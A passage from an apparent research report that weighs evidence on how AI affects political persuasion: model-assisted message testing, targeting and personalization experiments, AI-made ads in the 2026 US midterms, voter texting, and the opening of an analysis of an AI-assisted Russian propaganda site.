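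### Using predictions to decide what to test

A language model can score a hundred drafts in minutes for almost nothing, but its scores correlate modestly at best with the drafts' measured persuasiveness. A survey ranks drafts more accurately but costs more per draft. The obvious plan is to have the model shortlist drafts and test only those on people.

The earlier middle case, with an average effect of 1.2 points and a spread of 0.5, illustrates what that could be worth if the AI forecaster has an *r* of 0.3. The *r* value is a guess, since no study has measured it for drafts on the same political issue. Testing uses 2,500 people per draft at $2.50 per person.

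| How the campaign chooses | Cost of choosing | Expected effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist picks from 5 (*r* = 0.1) | Staff time | 1.26 |
| AI forecaster picks from 100 | Almost nothing | 1.58 |
| Survey tests 5 | $31,250 | 1.61 |
| AI forecaster shortlists 5 of 100, survey tests those | $31,250 | 1.89 |
| Survey tests all 100 | $625,000 | 2.08 |

Testing the shortlist gets about three quarters of the gain from testing all hundred drafts, with a twentieth of the tests. This requires a hundred drafts that really differ, which is where cheap generation becomes useful. If the forecaster's *r* is 0.1, testing the shortlist is only slightly better than testing five drafts picked at random.

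Statisticians have worked out how to combine human data with model predictions without letting the model's errors distort the result. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) start from the premise that simulated respondents are unreliable by themselves. They therefore use predictions as an extra measurement inside an experiment on people, not as a replacement for it, and offer software that helps researchers split a budget between human data and predictions.

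### Who has feedback about real opinion change

All these methods work better with records of how real people's opinions changed. This is most obvious for tests and reward models, but it applies to forecasting too. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The best model's predictions for unseen studies were 36% closer to the pattern of people's actual answers. If drafts are easy to produce and strategists can't rank them, these records may be the scarce input, and whoever holds them may have the advantage.

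Campaigns hold some of this data. Hewitt and colleagues say that the vast majority of campaigns' experiments remain private, and experiments from the current election are more useful than old ones because what persuades voters changes. Social media platforms can randomly vary which posts people see and record what they do next, although they would have to add a survey to learn what people think. AI developers see conversations in which users explain their views, sometimes at length, but they would need a control group to know whether the chatbot changed those views, since people also change their minds for other reasons.

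The advantage has limits. Anyone can buy survey responses, and 56,283 of them at $2.50 each would cost about $140,000, although testing a nine-minute conversation would cost more than testing a short advertisement. Kolluri and colleagues built their dataset from open experiments that anyone can download. The data also did little for the best models in conversation, where the reward model added well under a point. Feedback seems most valuable to a campaign that publishes the same message to a very large audience. Better data won't solve the bigger problem of a group that has no audience.

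Covert operators are usually in that position, and they also get poor feedback. They can see views, likes and shares, but they can't easily question the people who saw a post, because that might lead someone to ask who is behind it. A state with money could commission ordinary surveys on its themes to help it choose arguments, but those surveys would not show whether its fake accounts had changed anyone's mind.

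Whether likes and shares are a usable substitute depends on how well they track persuasion, but none of the studies of message choice measured both for the same posts. The nearest evidence comes from the two British petition experiments, where changing opinions and winning signatures took different approaches and the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. Sharing a post is probably more like signing a petition than changing one's mind. If so, an operator who keeps the most-shared posts would learn what excites existing supporters while believing that the posts were winning converts. The review that Hewitt and colleagues cite conflicts with this, since it found that the same messages tended to do best on both attitudes and behaviour. But it compared messages with different content, whereas the petition experiments compared ways of holding a conversation, and getting a supporter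 to act is a different task from persuading an opponent.

Ratings of how persuasive a message seems are a poor proxy for real opinion change, because people are bad at predicting which messages work. A language model's ratings have the same problem if nobody has checked them against measured changes in opinion.

Shares do measure reach, which a campaign needs. Reach varies far more from post to post than persuasive effect does, so an operator who selects for shares may still increase the total effect, as long as some of the extra viewers don't already agree.

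## Targeting: matching the message to the person

Message tests, reward models and AI forecasts are all used to find the draft that works best across a whole audience. A campaign that knows something about each recipient can also send different messages to different people. It can choose which of its existing messages each group sees, or it can write a new message for each person, which is personalization. People often confuse the two, and campaigners and journalists call both microtargeting, usually when several personal details go into the decision. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) distinguishes both from finding an audience, such as identifying likely supporters and sending them all the same reminder to vote.

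### Choosing which message each group sees

To match messages to people, a campaign must know how each group responds to each message. It has to show the messages to thousands of people, record their traits and opinions, and fit a statistical model to the results. It also needs a way to deliver each message to the right group.

MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes a large test of targeting that Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues published in 2023. In the first phase, which had more than 23,000 participants, some people watched one of many video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income, while a control group got only basic information about the policy. The researchers trained a model on the results to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person. They then showed more than 5,000 new participants the ad the model picked for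 them, the ad that had done best overall, a random ad or no ad.

Matching ads to one characteristic, such as party, produced an effect about 70% larger than showing everyone the best single ad. Druckman reports a gain of about 200% over an arbitrarily chosen ad. Adding a second, third or fourth characteristic brought no further gain. In another experiment, with ads that covered several issues, targeting did no better than the best single ad.

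An extension of the selection formula shows when targeting pays. Suppose a campaign has *k* drafts and *G* equally large groups, and knows every draft's effect on every group. Let σ be the spread of the drafts' effects within a group, and ρ the correlation between the drafts' effects on one group and on another. Choosing a draft for each group, instead of one for everybody, adds

σ × *m*(*k*) × (1 − √((1 + (*G* − 1) × ρ) ÷ *G*))

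With five drafts, two groups and a spread of 0.5 points, the gain from targeting is about 0.01 points if the groups respond almost alike (ρ = 0.9), 0.08 if they respond somewhat alike (ρ = 0.5), and 0.29 if drafts that work on one group tend to fail on the other (ρ = −0.5).

The gain Tappin and colleagues found is so large that, by this formula, the groups' rankings of the ads must have been almost unrelated or even opposed. That is more plausible for immigration, which divides the parties, than for basic income. Velez and colleagues note that both random and optimized ads shifted opinion on basic income, while only the targeted ads clearly shifted opinion on the immigration policy.

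A real campaign also has to estimate these effects, and splitting the sample makes the estimates worse. Suppose ρ is 0.5, 2,500 people see each draft, and their answers vary as much as in the earlier testing example. Choosing a draft for each group from that group's 1,250 results per draft adds less than 0.01 points over choosing one draft for everyone from all 2,500. Knowing the effects exactly would add 0.08. Pooling information across groups with statistical methods recovers some of the loss, but each extra characteristic splits the sample again. That may be why the later characteristics added nothing.

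Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, simulated a targeted campaign during the 2020 presidential race with five ads attacking Joe Biden. Ads chosen by people's traits moved unaligned voters who had not yet voted, an audience campaigns particularly want. Messages aimed at one group can backfire when others see them. Druckman describes research in which Spanish-language ads raised support for candidates among bilingual voters but lowered it among people who spoke only English.

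AI makes it easier to draft messages, but not to gather evidence about how groups respond to them. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that this evidence is much harder to get in politics than in selling goods. Simulated voters are a poor substitute for it because they are weak at predicting which messages will work on one group but not another, and targeting depends on those predictions.

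### Writing a new message for each person

Personalizing a message requires a profile of the recipient and time to write for them. AI can do the writing and help build the profile. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites research in which models inferred political preferences from as little as one tweet. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, found that content creators and people who counter propaganda both described the use of AI to tailor messages to narrow audiences.

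The method takes little skill. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 a list of a person's characteristics and asked for an argument of about 200 words to persuade that person. The 8,587 American participants had supplied up to ten details, including age, occupation, religion and party. Some read a message based on one to nine of their own details, some read a message based on incorrect details, and some read an untailored message. A control group read no message.

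On average across four issues, the untailored message moved opinion by 6.2 points, the tailored one by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.1. The gap between the tailored and untailored messages could be due to chance, but its *p*-value implies a margin of error from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of just under 1, so a large benefit from tailoring is unlikely. Each additional detail added 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes that put readers off.

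Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, added conversation to the comparison. In May 2024, GPT-4 tried to move 3,681 Americans away from their views, in one experiment on immigration and in another on politics in the classroom. Participants in the treatment groups got one of four things:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to their background and views
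- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 drew out the person's own reasons to reconsider

These generally moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message, and the interview was often the weakest. But the experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, roughly half the effect of a message, so they could easily have missed a small gain from tailoring.

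The finding on conversation conflicts with the *Levers* study, in which conversations were about 3 points more persuasive than a message. One possible reason is that Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade one another, while the most persuasive *Levers* prompt asked for facts and evidence.

In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models more information about each participant. One method added the participant's starting opinion, and their written reasons for it, to the model's prompt. A second trained the persuading model on that material plus nine personal details, and a third trained the reward model on the same information. The average gain in persuasion was 0.43 points, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 0.6, and no method gained more than 1 point in any experiment.

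That gain is about 4% of a typical conversation's effect. If it carried over to posts, the five people with the trade treaty would win about 17 opponents on top of their 400, but they would need profiles of 200,000 voters and a way to send each one a separate message.

### Experiments in which personalization helped

The strongest evidence for personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans debated a social or political question online for about ten minutes, each arguing an assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents were told the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they faced.

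The researchers compared every group with people whose human opponent lacked those facts. When GPT-4 had the facts, the odds that people agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher. When GPT-4 lacked them, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human debaters did no better with the facts than without them. By these estimates, having the facts improved GPT-4's odds by about 49%. But each GPT-4 group had only 150 debates, and the *p*-value for the difference between the groups was 0.04, so the true gain could be much smaller.

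Other positive results come from matching messages to personality. Matz and colleagues (2024) reported that people found AI messages more persuasive when these fitted their psychological profile. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political ads were more persuasive when matched to personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found in three studies that personality-matched political ads kept an advantage even when pop-ups warned people about the targeting.

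In the donation experiments by Caffier and colleagues, writers tailored their posts to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, with mixed results. In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, personalized posts drew 13.7% of the bonus each, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts, so better AI writing can't explain the change. The second experiment used different human writers, who wrote for people like themselves, but the gain from personalization did not differ significantly between human and AI posts.

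### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the tailored message is compared with. On the NATO issue in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, the untailored message moved opinion by 8.4 points, the tailored one by 5.6, and the wrongly tailored one by 1.0. A study that compared only the last two would have reported that personalization makes a message almost six times as persuasive. Matching can look valuable simply because a mismatch makes a message less persuasive.

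Results also depend on whether researchers measure opinions or ratings of the message. Jones and Bergen point out that Simchon and colleagues measured how effective the ads seemed, not whether they changed beliefs. In the second donation experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's personalized and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, although personalized posts raised more money overall. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites charity conversations in which changing the AI's style altered trust and empathy without consistently changing donations. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) found no detectable link between matching a message to someone's personality and their immediate rating of it.

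Simulated audiences can also overstate the benefit of personalization. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which simulated users predicted that personalized chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour. With real participants, the personalized chatbots did not change behaviour significantly more than a chatbot that had no personal information.

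The amount of data explains less, since GPT-4 gained from six facts in the debates and nothing from up to nine in the written messages. The format may matter more. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to pick an argument, and they suspect the facts helped it decide which issues to raise. A chatbot that makes 25 claims in a conversation can cover most of the arguments anyway, and it can learn what the other person cares about from their replies.

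| Study | Format | What the writer knew | Gain over an untailored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Written message | One to nine personal details | −1.4 points, could be chance |
| Argyle and colleagues | Written message | Background and views | None detectable |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Levers* | Conversation | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine details | +0.43 points |
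| Salvi and colleagues | Timed debate | Six details | About 49% higher odds of agreement |
| Caffier and colleagues | Social media post | Four details | None, then +2.6 points of a bonus |

Stronger models might do better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree with their critics that their result does not rule out AI improving personalized persuasion. But the *Levers* study found only a small gain, even though it included GPT-4.5 and two methods that trained models on personal data.

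### The audience, the grievance and the moment

In all these experiments, the researchers decided whom to address, what to discuss and when. A campaign has to make those decisions itself, and they may matter more than tailoring. Suppose a quarter of voters are open to changing their minds about the trade treaty and the rest won't move. An average effect of half a point then means open voters move by 2 points. If the five people could choose their 200,000 readers so that half were open voters instead of a quarter, they would win 800 opponents instead of 400.

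It is uncertain whether anyone can find those voters. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research finding that political messages sway people in broadly similar ways whatever their demographic traits, so a voter file may be little help in identifying who is persuadable. On Wisconsin, the University of Wisconsin's alumni magazine, reports a study led by Young Mie Kim in which more than 10,000 Americans installed an app that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. People who saw Facebook ads discouraging voting were 1.9% less likely to vote. The ads may have kept them at home, or the advertisers may have picked people who were already unlikely to vote, so the study doesn't settle whether campaigns can find persuadable voters.

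Social judgment also includes choosing a community and knowing how to talk there. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had a model reply to toxic comments in political forums on Reddit. They tried 36 combinations of training and context, such as the preceding messages and the user's earlier posts. A few simple combinations made the replies seem more persuasive, but several others made them worse. They also cite a field experiment in which replies written for the specific hateful post increased toxicity, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posting. In both studies, the researchers had already chosen the community.

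Campaigns have long used people to find out which grievances matter to local voters. Druckman recounts that in 1948 Harry Truman sent observers ahead of his campaign train to learn what worried people at each stop. An AI system could search local news for the same purpose, but no experiment seems to have compared its choice of issue with a local organizer's.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion* comes closest to testing the choice of when to speak, because its chatbot had to judge when a conversation offered a natural opening. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because talk about jobs and money would provide many openings, and they expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the argument. After five weeks, only a third had. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings had more than twice as many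 persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The stealth group was also more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. The control group's chatbot never deliberately argued for or against basic income, so the experiment can't show whether a person with a better sense of timing would have done better.

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) comes closest to testing a model's judgment about audiences. It examines whether a model can tell if someone with given demographic traits would find an argument convincing, but this is still a matter of choosing a message for a known audience. Nobody seems to have measured how much choosing a better audience, community, grievance or moment helps a persuasion campaign, whether a person or an AI system makes the choice.

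The claim that human judgment is the bottleneck is most plausible for these decisions, but no measurements support it there. The political practitioners' poor record at predicting which messages persuade is a reason not to assume that they understand audiences well. Some of what looks like social judgment may also be information, such as a forum's slang or current disputes, which a model could use if someone supplied it. In that case, a propagandist may need an informant inside the community more than a skilled strategist.

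## Election campaigns and the look of AI advertising

Aesthetic judgment should matter most in images and video. Readers easily miss a clumsy phrase in a long text, but a distorted hand or a joke that falls flat can spoil a whole ad. The most direct comparison of human and AI video comes from ads for consumer brands. Political campaigns later used AI video heavily in the US midterm elections of November 2026, but an election provides much weaker evidence than a controlled test.

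### Brand ads with no human creative

The polling firm Ipsos and Syracuse University tested 20 ads on 3,000 US consumers for Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026). Ten were 30-second ads that professionals had made for major brands with little or no AI. Adam Peruta, a Syracuse professor, gave each of these to Google's Gemini, which inferred its creative brief, the document that sets an ad's audience, message and tone. Gemini then used the brief to write a new concept and a list of shots, which OpenAI's video model Sora 2 turned into a rival ad for the same brand. Nobody edited the videos, but some took several attempts to generate without errors such as distorted bodies and people eating strangely.

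Ipsos showed the ads amid distractions, to imitate real viewing, and scored them on two indexes that it has checked against market data. The human-made ads scored 14% higher than the AI ads on the index for short-term sales and 17% higher on the index for long-term brand strength. Only 25% of viewers who saw an AI ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. Even so, more viewers found the human ads entertaining (55%, against 48% for the AI ads) and eye-catching (56%, against 52%).

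AI did best with simple ads. Its ads for Febreze and Herbal Essences, which presented a problem, a product and a reason to believe in it, were among its strongest. It did worst with ads that relied on story or attitude. The Fiat brief asked for a defiant, playful ad, and the AI version was one of the least moving in the set. The best of all 20 ads was a human-made holiday story for the pet shop Chewy, while the AI version was average.

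The quality of the brief seems to have mattered for both kinds of ad. The Cheerios brief presented the cereal as a way to look after your heart for the sake of the people who depend on you, and both Cheerios ads scored near the top of Ipsos's database. This is one brand out of ten, but it fits the idea that a good brief raises the average quality of the drafts.

The test helped AI by supplying its strategy, since Gemini extracted each brief from a finished human ad. But the human ads had presumably been through an agency's whole process of rejecting and revising ideas, while the AI ads only had to be free of obvious errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores of different AI ads for the same brief had a standard deviation of 20% of their average. Making five versions and picking one with a good message test, whose results correlated with the scores at an *r* of 0.7, would raise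 the expected score by about 16%, enough to close the short-term gap. Picking with an *r* of 0.1, roughly what political practitioners manage, would raise it by about 2%.

Ten ads on each side is also a small sample. With the same spread of 20%, two equally good sets of ten would differ by 14% or more by chance about one time in nine, although comparing ads for the same brands reduces this risk. Ipsos says the result matches an earlier test, Ipsos (2025), in which 1,500 people rated ten real campaigns that had used AI to different degrees. But NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes a study in which visual ads created by AI outperformed both human-made ads and ads that AI had only modified.

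It is unclear how far this applies to politics. Cereal advertisers want people to remember a product, while campaigns want to change votes that party loyalty has often already decided. In the archive of campaign experiments from 2018 and 2020, high production value did not consistently predict how persuasive an ad was. In Greenwood (2026), *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, Peruta advises advertisers to test what they make, as they have done for decades.

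### A test with political ads

Higher Ground Labs, which funds political technology for Democrats and progressives, tested the question more directly in *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024). In August 2024, agencies made 15 short videos and images about abortion to influence the presidential vote, working under four sets of rules that each allowed more AI than the last. According to Campaigns & Elections' *Fear Not Humans, AI Is Not Here for Your Campaign Job*, the agencies had $7,500 for a video and $1,000 for an image. The researchers then showed the ads or a placebo to 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states.

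Ads made with AI could match the human-made ones but did not always. Results improved as the rules allowed more AI, viewers showed no sign of a backlash, and teams that knew AI well did best. If the most experienced teams also made the ads with the most AI, their skill could explain the improvement.

Even a study of this size could not reliably have detected a modest difference. If the researchers split the sample evenly, about 9,500 people saw the ads made under each set of rules. When answers vary by 25 points on a 100-point scale, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about one point or more between two sets, which is larger than the 0.8-point total effect of the average ad in the 2020 presidential race. The trend may be real, but a few unusually good ads could also have produced it.

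### From almost nothing to $187 million

AI played a much smaller role in the 2024 elections than campaigns and governments had prepared for. PolitiFact counts sixteen states that passed laws on AI in elections, many requiring a disclaimer on synthetic media close to polling day. But the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in that year's campaigns.

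By May, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 AI ads for the 2026 midterms, with about $20 million behind them. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million behind them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The total was 220 videos and more than $137 million by October 11, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Republican campaigns and their allies accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. More than 70% of the videos had no disclosure that AI had helped make them.

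Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives a later total from the journalism institute Poynter and says that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans. That figure more likely refers to spending than to the number of ads, since the Republican share of spending was already 88% in October. If it referred to the number of ads, Republicans would have had to release about 200 more in the last weeks of the campaign while nobody else released any, unless Poynter counted differently.

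These sums mostly paid for showing the ads, which AI had made cheap to produce. Spending averaged about $620,000 per AI ad by October 11. The total was less than 2% of the more than $10 billion that the testing company Grow Progress expected to be spent on political advertising in the midterms.

The Wesleyan researchers call their count an underestimate. They found AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and staff who looked for AI visuals and deepfakes (videos of people doing or saying things they never did). They would probably have missed an AI ad that looked like ordinary footage and carried no disclaimer. The catalogue therefore over-represents ads that look AI-generated and can't show how good the best AI ads had become.

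### When a weaker ad is worth running

A campaign could accept a weaker ad if it saves enough money. Let *B* be the total budget for one ad, *C* the cost of having people make it, and *d* the share of the effect lost by using AI, and suppose that AI production costs almost nothing. The human-made ad leaves *B* − *C* for buying an audience. The AI ad leaves all of *B*, but each viewer is worth only 1 − *d* as much. AI therefore wins more votes when

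*C* ÷ *B* > *d*

If the 12% gap in Ipsos's short-term index applied to votes and an ad cost $15,000 to make (the figure Hewitt and colleagues used in their simulations), AI would be the better choice for budgets below $125,000. A strategist made this case to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, describing a small campaign that lacks "a $200,000 production budget" but still needs many digital ads.

For an ad with $620,000 behind it, the same calculation favours human production. Using AI would save $15,000 on production but lose about $74,000 worth of effect. So either the groups that put large sums behind AI ads made a mistake, or their ads were better than the Ipsos gap suggests, or they wanted something else from AI, such as scenes that nobody could film.

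### Memes and deepfakes

Many of the best-known AI ads showed scenes that never happened. Deseret News (2026) describes a 40-second ad from the Texas Senate primaries in which Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, danced with the Democratic candidate Jasmine Crockett. Ken Paxton, Cornyn's challenger in the Republican primary, paid for it. The video was obviously fake, and its point was that Cornyn was too friendly with the other party. According to Rogelberg, a Paxton ad in the general election campaign showed his new opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender.

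Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) places the cartoonish ads for Spencer Pratt, the Los Angeles mayoral candidate, closer to memes than to deepfakes. The distinction matters for aesthetic judgment because a deepfake has to look real, while viewers are supposed to notice that a meme is fake, and it has to be funny and easy to share. Better video models help with realism, but a person probably still had to think of the jokes in these ads. Ipsos's test had no person in that role, so its finding that AI is weak at stories and humour may not apply to the Pratt ads.

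Some ads still tried to look realistic and failed. In an ad showing the Texas Republican Wesley Hunt in a polling place, The Texas Tribune (2026) pointed out blurred signs, an oddly folded flag, unnatural movements and an overly polished look. These observations don't show that voters noticed the flaws or cared about them.

The law also gives campaigns a reason to prefer cartoons. There is almost no federal legislation on AI campaign ads, and many states require disclosure on potentially deceptive deepfakes but are more lenient with clear satire. When New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican's AI ad for lacking a label, the Republican replied that it was satire. A campaign that wants to avoid a label is therefore safer with an absurd ad, even if a realistic one would be more persuasive.

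In a national survey for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, voters were uncomfortable with the most public-facing uses of AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*). In the Ipsos study, 79% wanted companies to disclose their use of AI, but most participants who learned that an ad was AI-made said it did not change their opinion of the brand. The 2024 political test found no backlash, and AI labels had only a small effect on written messages, which suggests that this discomfort does an ad little harm when people judge its content.

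None of those tests included an opponent who publicly criticized the fake. Talarico used Paxton's ad to accuse his rivals of lying and to promote his own attempts to ban deepfakes. Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan project, warned that candidates may spend more time correcting false claims and less on their own platforms, and that voters who recognize an ad as AI-generated may still absorb its claims. He also expects some voters to stop believing anything, which would harm everyone and would not appear in the measured effect of any single ad.

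### What strategists said about craft and testing

Many campaign professionals did not see ads as the main use of AI. In a survey described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, only 15% of campaign consultants said that generating creative content had been a valuable use of AI. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports that generated content in the California primary was most visible in the Los Angeles mayor's race, but that most AI use was behind the scenes. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican strategists were using AI to simulate how voters felt about events such as the Iran war and to scan social media for trends.

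Trent Wisecup, an ad maker with three decades of experience in statewide campaigns, gives the fullest defence of craft in *AI Didn’t Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026). He says he used to need about five minutes to write a script his client would approve, and that AI has added hours to his week. He gave Gemini 125 of his award-winning ads and revises each important script until the model grades it an A. He then has Claude grade it too, because he knows that models flatter their users. For the biggest projects, he tests ideas on two simulated voters, a man and a woman, with invented biographies and AI-made portraits.

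Wisecup uses AI as a critic. He says the simulated panels give insights as good as those of the best focus groups he has attended, but he reports no measured effect on voters. Research on prediction also suggests a weakness in his method. A model that has seen only his 125 winning ads can learn what they look like, but not what separates them from ads that failed. Awards also reflect the taste of other professionals, who are poor at predicting which messages persuade. And if simulated voters give in to almost any argument, approval from two of them is weak evidence that a script will persuade real voters.

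Vendors published some results from testing real voters in this cycle, though none seems to have compared AI-made political ads with human-made ones. Grow Progress tested what would move people to vote for Democrats, and reports in *Contrast, Don't Just Criticize* that the answer was to contrast the two parties. This finding is about what an ad should say, so it applies whether a person or an AI makes the ad. Swayable, which ran tests for most battleground House campaigns in 2025, argues that persuasion is possible on most issues. It thinks the average result on an issue mostly reflects the quality of the messages campaigns tested, and prefers to look at the top 10% of ads.

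That preference makes sense if execution matters more than topic, but the best test results are partly luck. Suppose the true effects have a spread of 0.5 points and 350 people see each ad, as in the 2020 races below the presidency. The top tenth of ads would then test about 2.5 points above average, but their true effects would be about 0.3 points above average. Unless the company corrected for this, its results would exaggerate the advantage of its best ads. Swayable and Grow Progress also sell tests, so they have a reason to present testing as valuable.

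### Texting with voters

Some campaigns used AI to text voters directly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that tried AI texting, mostly to gather more people's views and occasionally to change them. Deseret News reports that chatbots gave out candidates' talking points in private text messages.

AI can be very persuasive in conversation, but few voters will talk with a campaign's AI. AI calls in 2024 were an early sign of this. According to The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024), the company Civox made hundreds of thousands of robocalls for about a dozen campaigns, and fewer than one in ten people picked up. Most of those who answered one candidate's calls hung up within seconds.

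About 10,000 of the 1.1 million people texted in the Wisconsin court election answered the AI assistant. If it moved them by a lasting five points, as in Chen and colleagues' survey, the campaign would gain about 500 votes. The opening text could matter just as much, since moving all 1.1 million recipients by 0.05 points would gain about 550. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in an election, and people who reply to a campaign's texts may already support it.

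The other aim, hearing from more voters, may be more valuable. Ten thousand replies give some idea of what worries people. But the people who reply are an unusual 1% of the electorate, so a campaign that treated them as typical could choose the wrong message.

### Why the election result can't settle the question

Republicans ran most of the AI ads and then lost ground in November. But the parties also differed in almost everything else that affects an election, so the result doesn't show that the ads failed or that voters punished the party for using them.

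The national mood was against the Republicans. According to Grow Progress, prices were rising faster, voters disliked the war with Iran, and the Trump administration's approval ratings were historically low. A president's party also usually loses seats at the midterms. But Republicans had more money behind them. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), supporters of Republican Senate candidates spent $267 million on ads between September 28 and October 11, while supporters of Democrats spent $196 million. The Republicans did worse despite having more AI ads and more money, but this doesn't show that either one loses votes.

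Campaigns also chose whether to use AI. Ridout attributes the Republicans' lead to their more favourable view of the technology, which makes their voters less likely to object. If so, the ads ran mostly where they would cause the least offence, and their record is weak evidence of how other voters would react. A single race doesn't settle the question either. Paxton, who ran the dancing ad, beat Cornyn for the nomination, and a believer in AI ads could cite that win as easily as a sceptic could cite the November result.

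The effect in dispute is also much smaller than the swings between elections. At the $200 per net vote that Hewitt and colleagues assumed, $187 million would win about 935,000 votes. If the AI ads were 12% weaker than human-made ones would have been, using them meant about 112,000 fewer votes, or roughly 0.1% of the hundred million or so people who vote in a midterm. Other influences on voters, such as a change in petrol prices, could easily hide a difference that small.

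### What a randomized comparison would need

To find out whether AI ads work better or worse, someone would have to decide by chance who sees which kind. Both sides would need the same candidate, brief and budget, and several teams would have to make each kind, so that one talented agency did not decide the result. The test would also need many ads. To detect a given gap reliably, the number of ads of each kind must be at least

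16 × (spread of message effects ÷ gap)²

In the 2020 races below the presidency, the spread in ads' effects was between a third and a half of the average effect. Detecting a 12% gap would therefore take about 120 to 280 ads of each kind, even if the researchers could measure each ad's effect perfectly. Wesleyan had found only 220 AI ads nationwide by October 11. Making both versions from the same brief would reduce the number of ads needed, because the two would tend to succeed or fail together.

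The survey would also need about 480,000 respondents for each kind of ad. That figure comes from the same formula, with the variation between people's answers in place of the spread, and assumes that the average ad moves vote choice by 1.2 points, which makes a 12% gap about 0.14 points. At $2.50 per respondent, the whole survey would cost about $2.4 million, a little over 1% of what campaigns spent showing AI ads in 2026. A national party could afford that, but most single campaigns could not.

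Randomizing in a real election is much harder. A campaign could show AI ads in some television markets and human-made ads in others, then compare the votes. Suppose the ads move a market's result by half a point, so that the gap between the two kinds is 0.06 points, while results vary by about 3 points for reasons that past elections can't predict. By the formula, the test would need 40,000 markets on each side, but the United States has only about 210. Researchers could use such a test to find out whether a campaign's ads work at all, but they would need surveys to compare AI ads with human-made ones.

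## Covert influence operations and the problem of reach

Covert influence operators have to find an audience while hiding who they are, unlike candidates, who can buy one under their own names. Outsiders rarely see how these operators do it. One of the clearest views comes from a Russian-linked website that switched to AI, which let researchers compare its output before and after the change.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

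DC Weekly looked like an American news site, but its journalists were fictional. In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had collected a nearly complete record of its posts before the exposure. Their paper, *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (2025), analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day.

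Researchers dated DC Weekly's switch to AI to September 20, 2023. Until then, they could trace every story to a small group of other websites, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. DC Weekly had copied these stories word for word, sometimes replacing the source's name with its own. From September 20, searches for the articles' wording found no matches, but many articles had the same facts, quotations and images as a story that another outlet, often Fox News or Russian state media, had published that day. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

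After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months earlier in the year as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the gain. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staff or budget.

To measure the range of subjects, the researchers used a statistical model that sorts the words of each article into 28 topics. They then calculated each article's entropy:

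*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* × log *pᵢ*

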